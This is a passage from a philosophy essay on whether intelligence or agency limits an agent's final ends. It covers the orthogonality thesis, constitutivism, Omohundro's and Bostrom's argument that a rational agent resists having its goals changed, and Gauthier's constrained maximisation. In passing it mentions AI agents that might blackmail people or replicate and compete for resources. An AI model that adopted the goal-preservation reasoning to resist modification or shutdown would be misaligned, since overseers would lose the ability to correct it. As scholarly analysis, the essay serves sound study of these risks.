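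The conclusion is that such AI might drive humanity to extinction. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" means different things in them. In the claim about control it means general intelligence, like human intelligence but greater, and in the claim about goals it means skill in finding means to a given goal.

General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A machine that thought only about moves on the board would be harmless, however well it played. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step back this far would stop before questioning whether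 winning is worth so much. They think any such stopping point looks arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at choosing means is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about whether killing everyone is bad, but being able to consider a thought doesn't imply being able to believe it. As people become more intelligent, for example, they find it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", a Go-playing machine will conclude that killing everyone, other things being equal, isn't bad.

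That is a strange meaning for "bad", and people who condemn killing aren't talking about Go. Häggström's better reply is that the machine could understand what they mean and still not care. It might agree that killing everyone would break one of the Ten Commandments many times over, and go on planning how to win. We could be sure that the machine would change its mind only if we assumed that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three assumptions hold. He admits that his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that agents can have stable final ends of any kind, which would be false if all three were true.

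Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence would include the ability to think about ethics. This weakens one of Bostrom's replies, that a superb planner might lack the faculty for understanding moral facts. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", and an agent with no moral understanding would be worse than most people in an important domain. A better reply would be that the agent understands morality but doesn't care about it.

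But being able to question a goal doesn't determine whether an agent will keep it. Müller and Cannon point out that humans reflect on their goals and change them. However, the adult who lets the child win already cares about the child's enjoyment. The Go-playing machine has no other goal to appeal to unless reflection alone can supply one, and the two sides disagree about whether it can.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a position between theirs. An agent's final end may change as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the agent could settle on almost any end. If all three assumptions about morality are true, every sufficiently intelligent agent settles on the same one. But there might instead be a few dozen ends that agents could settle on, some good and some terrible. An agent could then start with almost any end but not keep it. Whether agents would protect their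 ends from such changes is a separate question.

### Did values and knowledge evolve together?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence is never neutral about values. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has judged it bad and, in effect, predicted that it is poisonous. Natural selection produced many such mechanisms, which eliminate bad choices before they can kill the animal. Perception works similarly, picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the rest. In Heylighen's view, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive and grow.

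Heylighen extends this claim from organisms to machines by appealing to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess contains far more possibilities. Heylighen concludes that any intelligence needs values to determine what it can ignore. On this view, a machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would have endless possible obstacles to consider, from termites to sunspots, so it would never become a threat.

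Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent must treat some things as more relevant than others, but what is relevant depends on the agent's aim. An agent that wanted to count the sand on Boracay would have to pay attention to tides and sieves, and could ignore nearly everything people care about. The calculation about chess doesn't show that a single aim is unworkable. Chess programs beat every human player without examining all those sequences, and some of them learned which moves look promising purely by playing to win. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that an agent in the open world needs many different filters. But on his own account, organisms have many filters because those filters served fitness. Selection for something else could presumably produce many filters that served that instead.

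Heylighen accepts that intelligent agents could have values hostile to ours. He warns that AI agents able to copy themselves might evolve such values and compete with people for electricity. So his argument supports the claim that every intelligence, not only every organism, has some values, but it doesn't show that those values must be like ours. The claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

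Heylighen's argument is more useful for judging which agents are likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict human writing, and he argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says there is zero probability that such a model, if asked to design a paperclip factory, would suggest using human flesh as raw material. That is too confident, since knowledge absorbed from human writing can evidently serve bad ends too. Heylighen himself says that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers must train models to refuse criminals who want help making bombs.

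A system that learns from people's writing is more likely to begin with something like their values than one with a randomly chosen end. This weakens Bostrom's 2012 prediction that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. He was thinking of designers who have to specify a machine's goals, whereas a language model can learn many human preferences without anyone listing them. Only experiments on trained models can show how stable those preferences are.

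## Does being an agent commit one to particular ends?

Some philosophers look for limits on an agent's ends in agency itself, not in intelligence. An ancient example is in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus claims that injustice makes people stronger than justice does. Socrates asks him whether a band of thieves could carry out a robbery if its members kept wronging one another. Thrasymachus admits that they could not, because they would quarrel and stop cooperating. Socrates infers that thieves who succeed must have some justice among themselves, so they are only half bad. He then argues that injustice within a single soul would also set its parts against each other, leaving the person unable to act.

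The thieves need very little justice, though. They have to share the loot fairly and not inform on each other, but they don't have to spare the householders. Similarly, someone whose desires and judgement work together may treat everyone else abominably. Plato's argument supports a claim about order within an agent, so anyone who wants to draw a moral conclusion from it must explain why that order requires treating outsiders decently.

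The modern descendant of this argument is constitutivism, the view that merely being an agent commits one to certain standards or ends. Michael Smith's *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015) describes it as the view that we can derive an account of reasons for action from abstract premises about action and agency. That account might be Kantian, hedonistic or something else. Smith also reports Eric Wiland's suspicion that getting reasons out of agency is like pulling a rabbit out of a hat, and that there must be a trick.

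### Korsgaard's unified agent

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard compares making oneself an agent to building a house. Giving shelter is a standard any house has to meet, so a builder who asks why hers should keep the rain out has not understood what she is building. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is making herself into an agent, and so has to meet the standards of agency. She thinks nobody can opt out, because choosing not to act is itself an action. The book develops her 1997 argument that commitment to an end requires a norm for ends.

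Korsgaard holds that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. To be an effective cause, you must take the means to that end. The cause must also be *you*, and not just some force at work in you. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister tonight and also wants to stay at home and read. If she waited to see which desire proved stronger, she would be a spectator of her own behaviour. Korsgaard argues that to choose, she must identify with a principle for choosing between desires like these, which is something over and above the desires themselves. Someone whose choice in each case had no implications for any other could identify only with the impulse of the moment. Korsgaard calls such a person "a mere heap" of impulses, and concludes that only someone with general principles can act.

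Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires an agent to have general principles, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could act on together. The first is much less demanding than the second, since she accepts "I shall do whatever I most feel like doing" as a general principle.

Even the modest conclusion is doubtful, as Garnett argued in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011). He borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother is deciding whether to give up her child for adoption. She concludes that the reasons favour it, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She does so on this occasion without following a principle about mothers or about any other child she might have, yet it would be strange to deny that she acts.

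Korsgaard answers cases like this by arguing that a case-by-case willer could say which impulse she identified with only by calling it "the one I am acting on now", which is empty. Garnett replies that the mother can think of her desire in general terms without wanting anything general, just as a child who knows what blankets are may still want only this blanket. He also asks why a principle should be any more truly "you" than a desire about which of your desires to act on, since a person can step back from either and question whether to follow it.

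The mother's case is convincing about single actions. Korsgaard could still reply that a creature who always willed this way would not be a unified agent, much as she says that people can violate the instrumental principle sometimes but not always. That reply is plausible for anyone with long-term projects, but it doesn't show that each action requires a general principle.

### How do bad people manage to act?

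If the standards of agency include morality, wrongdoers seem not to be acting at all. Korsgaard answers that agency comes in degrees. Just as a shabby house is still a house, a bad action is still an action, but it unifies the agent less well. Following Plato's account of badly governed cities and souls, she describes people ruled by honour, prudence, whatever they happen to want, or, worst of all, a single obsession. She thinks only the just person stays unified in all circumstances.

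Korsgaard gives the example of Jeremy, a student who does whatever he happens to want. He sits down to prepare for an exam, but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look at it, but before he finds it he meets a friend and agrees to have a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks Jeremy fails as an agent because each new impulse stops him from carrying out the one before.

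Garnett replies that Jeremy has followed his principle without a lapse. A just person could have the same evening. Each change of plan could have been sensible if the book were a rare edition Jeremy had been seeking for his father and the friend were someone whose love he hoped to win. The person with the obsession is a harder case for Korsgaard, because she ranks him as less unified than Jeremy even though he pursues power with the single-mindedness Jeremy lacks.

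Pauer-Studer (2017) observes in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that people who do evil often plan it carefully and seem thoroughly unified as agents. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's position. Korsgaard explains bad action by saying that wrongdoers give themselves the wrong law, but her justification of morality assumes that the categorical imperative is the only law a free will can give itself. Pauer-Studer would treat the categorical imperative as a rule that defines the practice of morality, as the rules of chess define chess. On this view, someone who rejects it outright stops being a moral agent but is still an agent. This is easier to believe, but it gives up the claim that agency alone commits people to morality.

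Much of the difficulty is that "unity" can mean different things. A terrorist organisation can be united in its ideology and scattered across the world, and a republic that divides power among separate institutions is not defective for doing so. Even if every agent needs some sort of unity, Korsgaard has to show that it is the sort morality provides.

Korsgaard's attempt to show this depends on the idea that people can share reasons. Suppose two people want the same object, and one of them thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. To be consistent, he must accept that the other has a reason to shoot him, so he has reason to shoot first. Korsgaard argues that someone who treats reasons as private in this way will also be at war with their own future self. In an example she takes from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give the peasants the estates he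 will inherit. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he fails as an agent because he treats his later reasons as mere obstacles.

But a thoroughly virtuous woman with good evidence that she would one day lose her moral sense might do the same, and perhaps ought to. Korsgaard can answer that the virtuous woman regards the coming change as a decline in rationality, while the nobleman sees only a difference in values. Garnett points out that if reasons can be private, the nobleman can also regard his own change as a decline. He might believe that every nobleman has a reason to give his land to his own serfs, and so expect his older self to go wrong. A person can therefore hold her later self to a standard other than the moral law.

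### Smith's ideal agent

Smith, a Humean about motivation and a moral rationalist, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would end up with the same basic desires. He now thinks that argument failed, and *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) explains why. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and reject them. One remains a utilitarian, and the other still thinks morality consists of principles people could agree on. We cannot say which of them has reasoned badly unless we already know what is desirable.

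Smith therefore starts again from what an agent is. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), he points out that on the Humean account of action, a man who tortures a baby for fun might be making no mistake in reasoning if fun is all he wants. Smith keeps this account and tries to derive more from it.

Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what makes one toaster better than another, and parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. Smith thinks agents are also such a kind. An agent forms beliefs about the world and tries to satisfy its final desires, so a good agent, in a non-moral sense, is one that knows the world and gets what it wants. An ideal agent has the capacities to do both in full and exercises them robustly, so it would succeed in a wide range of circumstances and not only those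 it happens to face.

In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Davis (2016) reconstructs the argument from Smith's papers of 2011 to 2015 and shows that the capacity to get what one wants can conflict with the capacity to know the world. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to believe that his late father was honest. If he is robustly good at getting what he wants, he will believe it even after finding letters that prove his father was a swindler. But then he is not robustly good at knowing the world.

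Smith could say that an ideal agent makes the best trade-off it can, but such an agent would have a divided mind. He prefers to remove the conflict by giving the man a further final desire not to interfere with how he forms beliefs, and making it stronger than his wish to think well of his father. Since this new desire makes the man's psychology more coherent, Smith concludes that every ideal agent has it.

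The same problem arises if the man wants to believe in his father's honesty next year. So an ideal agent will also want not to interfere with its future reasoning, and to make sure it will still be able to reason and get what it wants. If the argument works this far, it shows that every ideal agent has a particular final end, whatever else it wants.

A Humean can reply that the man could also settle his conflict in the opposite way, by deciding that he cares more about his comforting belief than about the truth. His desires would then fit together, although he would know less. Smith can call him a worse agent only by treating knowledge as part of what makes an agent good, whether or not it helps people get what they want. That view is reasonable, but Humeans don't have to share it.

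### From one's own capacities to everyone's

An agent depends on other people not to interfere with its reasoning, just as its future self depends on what it does now. Smith argues that it would be an "arbitrary distinction" for ideal agents to protect their own rational capacities but not other people's. An ideal agent therefore wants everyone to have rational capacities and does not want to interfere with them. On Smith's theory, people's reasons depend on what ideal versions of themselves would want them to do, so everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever their own desires. Smith means this to hold for every possible reflective agent, unlike David Gauthier's argument for morality, which he thinks applies only to people whose intentions others can partly read.

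In the 2024 paper, Smith reaches the same conclusion by comparing two theories. Both begin with an agent who has coherent desires, full knowledge of means, and self-control, which could be just a tendency to pinch himself when tempted. On what Smith calls the amended Humean theory, what this agent wants now for his future may still clash with what he will want then, so by doing what he has most reason to do today, he may lose the ability to do so later. Other agents may also stop him, unless their desires happen to fit with his, he can dominate them, or he never meets them.

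A Humean can imagine an ideal agent who wants to protect his own future capacities, but cannot say that an agent who lacks this desire is open to rational criticism. On Smith's preferred theory, lacking the desire is a rational fault. The desire also covers everyone's capacities, and ideal agents live among other ideal agents. These agents are therefore much less likely to thwart themselves or each other, and Smith takes this extra robustness as a reason to prefer the theory.

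This argument has a gap. An agent is protected by other people's desire not to interfere with him, so he would be just as safe if everyone else had that desire and he lacked it. Smith can answer that a standard for agents must apply to all agents alike, but he first has to show that the standard covers how agents treat each other. Each agent would be safer in a world of considerate agents, but it is not obvious why this makes a theory of reasons more likely to be true.

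In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016), Michael Bukoski criticised several steps in Smith's argument. Lindeman defends Smith against Bukoski in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, though she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

Bukoski asks why an ideal agent must stay ideal, given that a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until the missile hits its target, and that an agent's work has no such finishing point. She thinks realising one's final desires is more like spending time with friends, which has no built-in end, than like telling a joke, which is over after the punch line. This fits people who want to look after their families or stay healthy. It doesn't fit as well if an agent's only final end is to build one cathedral, because once the cathedral is built, the agent, like the missile,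 has no further use for its capacities.

Bukoski also complains that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses, for an excellent specimen of an agent and for the fully rational adviser whose desires determine a person's reasons. Lindeman answers that an adviser without the protective desires might spoil its own judgement, and would then be right about what is desirable only by luck. This is a good answer for the adviser's own capacities, but it doesn't explain why the adviser must care about other people's.

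Smith seems to assume that other people are relevantly like one's future self, which Bukoski thinks begs the question. Lindeman argues that Smith needs to assume only that an agent can affect both its future self and other people, and that it may come to depend on both. Since it could come to depend on anyone, an agent equipped to stay ideal whatever happens must want to protect everyone's capacities. She considers whether it could want to protect only its own capacities and help others as a means to that. She replies that even an ideal agent cannot foresee the future, so it might harm someone it later needed.

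However, people can deal with this kind of uncertainty by adopting cautious policies purely as means. A shopkeeper who can't tell which strangers will become customers may be polite to all of them without caring about any of them for their own sake. Other people can also threaten an agent, even if it depends on some of them. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that someone whose capacities an agent protects may later use them against it. An agent with a dangerous rival might be safer if it weakened him. The case for protecting one's own future capacities is therefore much stronger than the case for protecting everyone's.

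Even Smith's full conclusion would leave most ends open, since his ideal agents may do as they like as long as they help and don't interfere. These two requirements can conflict, for example when someone decides to take a drug that will damage her reasoning. Davis argues that not interfering usually matters more. Smith accepts that his argument leaves the content and weight of the reasons to help and not interfere vague, and he expects people to settle many of the details by agreeing on social rules.

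### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised an objection in 2006 that applies to every version of constitutivism. Chess has rules, and someone who ignores them is playing a different game, say shmess. If she asks why she should play chess and not shmess, telling her that the rules are part of chess doesn't answer her. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who resembles an agent but lacks whatever constitutivists believe all agents must have. In a passage that Ferrero (2009) quotes, the shmagent invites Korsgaard to classify its movements however she likes and asks, "But why should I be an agent?"

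Ferrero answers that people can't leave agency the way they can leave one game for another. Playing chess and giving it up are both actions, and so is deliberating about whether to be an agent. Anyone who asks the shmagent's question is therefore already an agent. Enoch replies that being unable to escape an activity doesn't show that one ought to engage in it. For example, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day may have no reason to try to win.

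Constitutivists can also reject the demand for a reason to be an agent. They want to explain what makes anything a reason, and that explanation need not begin with another reason, just as a biologist can explain why a cat is alive by describing molecules that are not alive. This reply is fair, but they still have to explain how the standard for a good agent gives people reasons when the standard for a good chess player does not.

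Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) raises the objection in another form. Leffler accepts that agents cannot reason their way out of agency, but thinks that some intelligent creatures might never have been agents in Korsgaard's sense. He imagines Martians whose beliefs and desires explain their behavior, with no need for universal principles. By Korsgaard's standards they are not agents, yet they know a great deal, weigh considerations, and reach conclusions about what to do. They seem to have reasons, and her theory cannot explain those reasons.

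The Martians are also a problem for anyone who hopes that being an agent limits which ends a capable planner can have. A philosopher can define "agent" so that only beings with the right principles qualify, but that definition would not make the Martians any worse at planning. Anscombe's argument about the saucer of mud has a similar limit.

Leffler allows that Smith may account for the Martians, because Smith derives reasons from the desires of ideal agents rather than from what actual creatures are like. He then asks why anyone should listen to an ideal adviser rather than one that is nearly as good. A knife doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to cut bread. An adviser might have circular preferences among lasagne, macaroni cheese and carbonara, but if it always prefers bolognese to all three, the flaw doesn't affect its advice about dinner.

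In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch asks Smith why we should care about the function of agency. Lindeman answers that Smith doesn't have to make anyone care about it, only to show that it explains reasons everyone has. That may be enough for a theory of reasons, but it gives no assurance about how an agent will behave, since an agent could have these reasons and ignore them.

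Leffler (2024) argues in *Rationality, Shmationality* that versions of the same objections also apply to constitutivist accounts of means–end coherence. Instrumentalists might have hoped that constitutivism could at least justify the instrumental principle, on the grounds that a being that never took the means to its ends would not be an agent.

### An agent that protects only its own capacities

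Suppose Smith can establish only the weaker conclusion that every well-functioning agent wants to preserve its own capacities to learn and to get what it wants. Such an agent would avoid deluding itself, letting its reasoning decay, or shying away from evidence that threatened a favourite belief. It would be well placed to keep acting sensibly as it learned.

Its ends would be less secure. The protective desire covers the agent's ability to satisfy whatever it will want in the future, which may differ from what it wants now. The locksmith could still refuse the drug that would make her love opera, because refusing it does not frustrate any desire she will later have. But if she knew she would come to love opera anyway, she could not lock her savings away from her later self without going against the protective desire. The young nobleman's contract would interfere with his later self in the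 same way. Such an agent would keep its competence while its ends changed, and its later choices might undo its earlier plans. How often this happened would depend on how strong the protective desire was compared with the agent's other ends, and Smith says only that it must be "suitably strong".

The weaker conclusion also gives other people little protection. The agent would have a reason to respect their capacities as long as it depended on them, as Plato's thieves had a reason to deal fairly with each other. But it could also make itself secure by becoming powerful enough to dominate them, a possibility Smith lists for his amended Humean agent.

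## Would a purely instrumental reasoner keep the ends it has?

Smith's ideal agents protect their abilities, whatever they may later want. A simpler argument suggests that an agent that reasons only about means would also protect its present ends, without needing a special desire to do so. Under the orthogonality thesis, such an agent could start with almost any end. If the argument is right, the agent will then try to keep that end.

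In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) described several "drives", tendencies he expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to have unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One is the tendency to protect its present goals. Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, whatever else they want, but nobody has a drive to file them.

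### Judging new ends by old ones

Suppose an agent wants only for there to be as many gardens as possible, and expects to create 100 if nobody alters it. An engineer offers to make it value music instead, after which it would put on 200 concerts and create only 10 gardens. It has to decide now, while it values only gardens, so it compares 100 gardens with 10, ignores the concerts, and refuses. If the engineer altered it anyway, it would value concerts instead and refuse any offer to change it back.

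Bostrom thinks that, for an agent, keeping its ends is in a sense more basic than surviving. A program that wants to plant gardens and can copy itself might accept deletion as long as a copy kept planting them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page from Omohundro's website, adds that such a system would still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its ends than of anyone else's.

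The argument assumes that the agent wants something in the world, such as gardens. An agent that wanted only to have its wants satisfied, whatever they were, might welcome the engineer's offer, or ask for wants that are even easier to satisfy. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) warns against confusing these two kinds of agent. Utility only records what an agent prefers, so a prisoner who wants a short sentence gains nothing, by his present preferences, from learning to love prison.

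The agent also has only a limited reason to protect its ends. Keeping its ends brings the gardener 90 extra gardens, so it would give up at most 90 to protect them. If its only end were to finish one garden today, it would have no reason to resist a change that came tomorrow. The agent can also resist only the changes it notices, and it may not notice a slow drift in its interests.

An agent with incomplete preferences may have less to protect. The woman who has no preference between nursing and the orchestra need not refuse a drug that would give her one. Tarsney presents preserving final ends as useful to agents "by default", but assumes that agents maximise the expectation of a single utility function, which the woman does not have.

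### When present ends recommend new ones

The same calculation can favour a change. Suppose a patron promises to plant 150 gardens if the gardener truly comes to share his love of music. The gardener now expects 160 gardens if it changes and 100 if it doesn't. It should accept, even though it will soon stop caring about the gardens it has gained.

Bostrom allows four kinds of exception to the rule that agents keep their ends:

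- Social signalling: an agent may gain from having ends that others can see and trust, such as keeping its agreements.
- Social preferences: others may care what ends the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own ends: it may want, for its own sake, to become an agent that acts from compassion.
- Storage costs: it may delete a part of its utility function that takes up memory and will almost never affect a choice, such as the gardener's ranking of gardens on Neptune.

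The patron's offer is a case of the second kind, as is an example from Self-Aware Systems in which criminal systems agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to stay out of prison. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by the ends it has beforehand, so these exceptions to the rule follow from the same reasoning that supports it.

Bostrom mentions a stranger possibility in a note. An agent might treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do, and adopt an altruistic end because this would be evidence that they had done the same. He points out that the agent could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment *as if* it had the altruistic end. But that isn't enough when other agents can tell whether it has the end or is only acting as if it does.

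People seem to change their ends more readily than the gardener would. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests she may already want to become someone who cares for another person that way, or may want the life of a parent, which brings the new end with it. Either explanation would fit the argument. But she may just think the child will be worth loving, and an agent that reasons only about means could not give that as its reason.

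### The robber and the toxin

When others can tell how an agent thinks, the agent may have reason to change more than its ends. Parfit (2001) discusses a case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* in which an armed robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats no longer work on him and that he is in no state to call the police. Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational.

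Under the drug, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He still has his old ends, but he can no longer take suitable means to them. He gave up that ability because doing so was the best means available. So an instrumental reasoner can have an instrumental reason to stop being one, at least while the robber is present.

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which an agent is paid for an intention alone. A billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind.

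She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will already have won or lost the money, so drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this at midnight, and if she is planning to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids added incentives, such as hiring a hitman to shoot her if she doesn't drink, as well as hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts.

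Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever it would pay them to intend, just as they cannot believe whatever they would like to. An intention rests on reasons for the act, and the woman has excellent reasons to intend to drink but none to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention. The agents in Tarsney's models couldn't either, because they choose at each point by what they can still achieve, without regard to their past choices.

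Kavka remarks in passing that the woman would find it easier if she were one of those strange people who pride themselves on never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person has a further end, which gives her a reason to drink that afternoon. The woman therefore has an instrumental reason to acquire that end. If she could do so before midnight, and the contract allowed it, she would pass the scan, drink the toxin, and be better off by her original standards than if she had not changed.

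### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

Ordinary agreements often raise the same difficulty, because each party wants the other to expect cooperation but may gain more by breaking the agreement. Philosophers and economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players independently choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

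| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, this led David Gauthier and others to think that we can learn something important about morality from the game.

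In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a rational agent would become a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with those it takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser takes the higher payoff, so in a single game it always defects. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier believed he had justified moral conduct from instrumental rationality alone. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can often but not always tell how they are disposed to act.

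To compare the two dispositions, let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a constrained agent mistakes a straightforward agent for another constrained agent and gets exploited.

Two constrained agents get 3 each if they recognise each other and 1 each if they don't, which averages 1 + 2*p*. A constrained agent that meets a straightforward one gets 0 if it is fooled and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − *q*. The straightforward agent gets 5 or 1 from the same meeting, an average of 1 + 4*q*, and always gets 1 from its own kind. Weighting these averages by how often each meeting happens gives the following expectations:

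- Constrained: *r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward: *r*(1 + 4*q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*rq*

Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. In every row of this table *p* is 0.9.

| *r* | *q* | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

Constrained agents do better exactly when *p*/*q* is greater than 3/2 + 1/(2*r*). If they make up half the population, they must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. The ratio is 3 in the first row and 2.25 in the second. It is 3 again in the last row, but there are too few constrained agents for cooperation to make up for the exploitation. At this ratio, they do better only when they are more than a third of the population.

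This makes it hard for cooperation to get started. If everyone else is straightforward, the first constrained agent expects 0.7 when it could have had 1. If everyone else is constrained, an agent expects 2.8 by staying constrained and only 2.2 by switching. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argued that Gauthier's argument can be taken to apply only to a single agent that joins a population of simple rule-followers. This matters because the formulas treat *r* as fixed. If all the agents choose their dispositions at once, each has to guess what the others will choose, and the calculation supports universal constraint and universal defection equally well as stable outcomes.

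### Changing preferences instead of dispositions

MacIntosh denied that Gauthier had shown cooperation to be rational, even where constraint benefits the agent. Suppose a constrained agent's partner has recognised it as constrained and cooperated. The agent's disposition can no longer affect the partner, and now only makes the agent accept 3 when it could have 5. The agent adopted the disposition because having it was beneficial, and by the same standard it should now drop it. A partner who foresees this won't cooperate in the first place. If the agent *can't* drop the disposition, the partner is safe, but the agent is then forced to act against what it still prefers, and MacIntosh thought the disposition would cause this behaviour without justifying it.

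He tried several repairs on Gauthier's behalf. Under one, an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best to have from now on. But the best disposition changes from cooperating to defecting once the partner has moved. The other repairs fail in much the same way.

MacIntosh proposed that the agent should change what it wants. At the start it most prefers to defect while its partner cooperates. Judged by that preference, it does best to acquire new preferences that will lead similar agents to cooperate with it. When it acts, it cooperates because it now wants to, and it no longer wants to defect. It maximises both when it changes its preferences and when it acts on the new ones. MacIntosh inferred that, in general, a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would serve those preferences better. The gardener's love of gardens passes this test when the engineer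 makes his offer and fails it when the patron makes his. An agent that passes the test has reflectively stable ends.

An agent that starts ranking mutual cooperation first may still have no reason to cooperate. Suppose both players value mutual cooperation at 40, defecting against a cooperator at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 25 from either choice, so has no reason to prefer cooperating.

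Two agents can have the same end and still fail to coordinate on the best means to it. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden imagines two footballers, one choosing where to pass the ball at the same moment as the other chooses where to run to meet it. If both choose left, the team has a 10% chance of scoring. If both choose right, it has an 11% chance, and if they choose differently it has none. Both want only for their team to score, yet each has a reason to choose right only if the other will. They can solve the problem by asking what they should do together, instead of each asking what to do given a guess about the other. Sugden interprets constrained maximisation as a form of this "team reasoning". If he is right, some cooperation depends on how agents reason, and giving them better ends won't produce it.

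MacIntosh avoided the need to guess by making the new preferences depend on what the other agent is like. From most to least preferred, his agent wants:

1. to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and anyone disposed always to cooperate or always to defect
2. mutual cooperation
3. to cooperate with agents who choose as if they shared its first two preferences
4. to exploit such agents
5. to cooperate while the other defects

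When two agents of this kind meet, each has a reason to cooperate before it knows what the other will do. Their preferences also aren't circular. If each agent's wish to cooperate depended on the other's wish to cooperate, neither would yet want anything definite.

MacIntosh held that these agents have become moral, because they now care about cooperating for its own sake. However, they still exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. They changed their ends only as much as they needed to win over wary partners, and they have no reason to be considerate to someone who cooperates with everybody.

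In other circumstances, the recommended ends would not be considerate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses Gauthier's treatment of deterrence, where someone may benefit from intending to strike back after an attack, even though actually striking back would not benefit them. If nothing except a sincere desire for revenge would deter the attacker, someone who hates harming people could have an instrumental reason to become vengeful.

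### Hiding, faking and useful irrationality

An opaque agent, one whose ends others can't see, has no strategic reason to change them. If others can't tell constrained agents from straightforward ones, they will trust both kinds equally often, so *p* cannot be greater than *q*. But constrained agents do better only if *p* is more than twice *q*, even when everyone else is constrained.

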